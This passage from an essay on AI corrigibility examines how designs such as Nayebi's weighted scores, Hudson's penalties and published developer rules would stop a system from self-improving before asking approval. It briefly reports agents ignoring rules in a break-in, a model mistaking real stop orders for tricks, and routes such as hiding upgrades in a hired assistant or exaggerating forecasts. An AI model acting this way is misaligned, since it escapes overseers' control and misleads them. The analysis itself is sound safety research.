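A system that leaves the timing to people has to propose an improvement and wait for an answer. Nayebi builds this into the agent's goals by giving it five separate scores. The first rewards waiting for approval and penalises acting without it. The others cover keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Each score has a smaller weight than the one before, and the gaps are large enough that safety outweighs the task whenever they conflict.

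Suppose approval has a weight of 7, the task has a weight of 1, and each score runs from −1 to 1. Acting without approval then lowers the total by 14 points, while the largest possible improvement on the task raises it by only 2, so even a perfect result can't make up for failing to ask. This works only because the task score is capped. If the system scored a point for every life saved, the prospect of saving enough lives would outweigh any fixed penalty.

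Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait for approval, and that small errors in learning the scores lead to a correspondingly small chance of failure. The result for many rounds is much weaker than it sounds, because the current round's safety scores can outweigh everything the agent could gain later only if later rounds count for very little. The theorem's conditions can hold only if each round counts for less than an eleventh of the one before. If each counts for a twelfth of the one before, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows about twelvefold with every added round. The guarantee therefore applies to an agent almost as short-sighted as one that considers only a single round, and provides little assurance about an agent planning years of research.

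Approval also takes people's time. An authority could hardly approve every prescription, so it would have to give standing permission for ordinary treatment and require a fresh decision for a new data centre or a retraining run. The system would need to recognise which actions require a fresh decision. Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, since a system can obey every instruction and do harm overall, or do good while ignoring its overseers. The proposal yields a net benefit only if the people who approve the system's plans are alert enough to reject harmful ones.

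Omohundro's objection arises again when a corrigible system builds or hires an assistant, because the system has achieved very little if that assistant is uncorrigible. Nayebi would have every new agent inherit the same five scores, and Hudson would penalise actions that create uncorrigible agents. But Hudson assumes that designers have a list of those actions, and suggests as a rough start any action that trains a neural network on an uncorrigible goal. That list would miss renting an uncorrigible assistant from another company. Nayebi also proves that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, though people can check a limited number of steps.

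Another approach gives the agent a single goal, which is to be correctable by its principal, the person in charge. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent deciding whether to learn English. Learning it would let the principal correct the agent in words, but would use resources the principal might need. When in doubt, the agent prefers to save resources, since the principal can spend them later but can't get them back once they're spent. Such an agent would judge self-improvement by whether it made the agent easier to correct. That seems a good test for deciding which upgrades to allow, but it is less helpful for deciding when to allow them, because waiting can also cause permanent losses, such as a patient dying while the agent saves its resources.

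All these proposals become harder to trust as the system grows more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits it could overcome. Either it values those limits, which means somebody has already solved the alignment problem, or its design makes them unbreakable, which nobody knows how to achieve. The paper leaves open whether such an agent might accept correction because it reasoned that people's trust was useful to it.

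### Rules that developers write

AI developers rely partly on written rules, which they use to train their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to seek power in unauthorised ways, undermine people's ability to retrain them or shut them down, or influence their own training in ways the people responsible for them would forbid. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or login details.

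Under either text, the disease system may not secretly rent a data centre to become a better researcher, but it may ask for one. The rules are less clear when the task seems to call for more capability. If the authority asks the system to "save as many people as possible in ten years", the system could argue that five years of improvement is part of the task. That argument fails if the authority asks it to treat the patients who arrive, using the processors it has. The timing therefore depends largely on how people word the request.

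Nobody has published how often models obey these rules when improving first would be worthwhile, and the tasks in the system-maintenance tests described earlier were too short for that. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can ignore such rules, at least without the usual safeguards. A model that accepts interruption in principle may still mistake a genuine order to stop for a trick, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did.

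Written rules do have an advantage over the mathematical designs because outsiders can read them. If a model breaks a published rule, its developer can't easily claim that it was behaving as intended.

### What each design does to the incentive

| Design | The incentive to improve first | What people can see or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon shorter than 1/g | Removes it | People assign any longer project themselves |
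| Satisficing | Weakens it, but still allows a powerful helper | Nothing new |
| Aversion to self-modification | Leaves it and blocks one route | Less than before, if the work moves to an outside assistant |
| Attainable utility preservation | Overrides it, unless the gain is large and cheap | The size of the penalty reveals the gain in power |
| Off-switch game | Leaves it, but makes asking worthwhile while the system is unsure | A proposal they can refuse |
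| Hudson's transformation | Leaves it, but removes the reason to resist correction | They can stop an improvement that has begun |
| Nayebi's five scores | Overrides it, with a guarantee for one round | A proposal they can refuse |
| Written rules | Override it if training succeeds | A public standard for judging conduct |

Only a short horizon completely removes the incentive to improve first, because it takes away the long-term goal that made improvement useful. Fourie (2025) offers an explanation in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. If people give a machine a long-term end, certain means become necessary for reaching it, much as a saw must be hard to cut wood. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI instead of trying to eliminate them as faults. For improving first, this is sensible advice as long as the system shows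 people what it plans to do, but it would be poor advice for a system that hid its upgrades in an assistant.

Designers can combine these methods, but some interfere with each other. A system that counts only this year's lives has no reason to propose five years of research, so an authority that relied on its proposals would never hear of a plan that could save 3,600 more people. The authority could instead use one system with a short horizon to treat patients and another with a long horizon to study possible improvements. The second system could only write reports, so it couldn't start an upgrade by itself. It could still exaggerate the benefits of one, so the authority would need someone else to check its forecasts.
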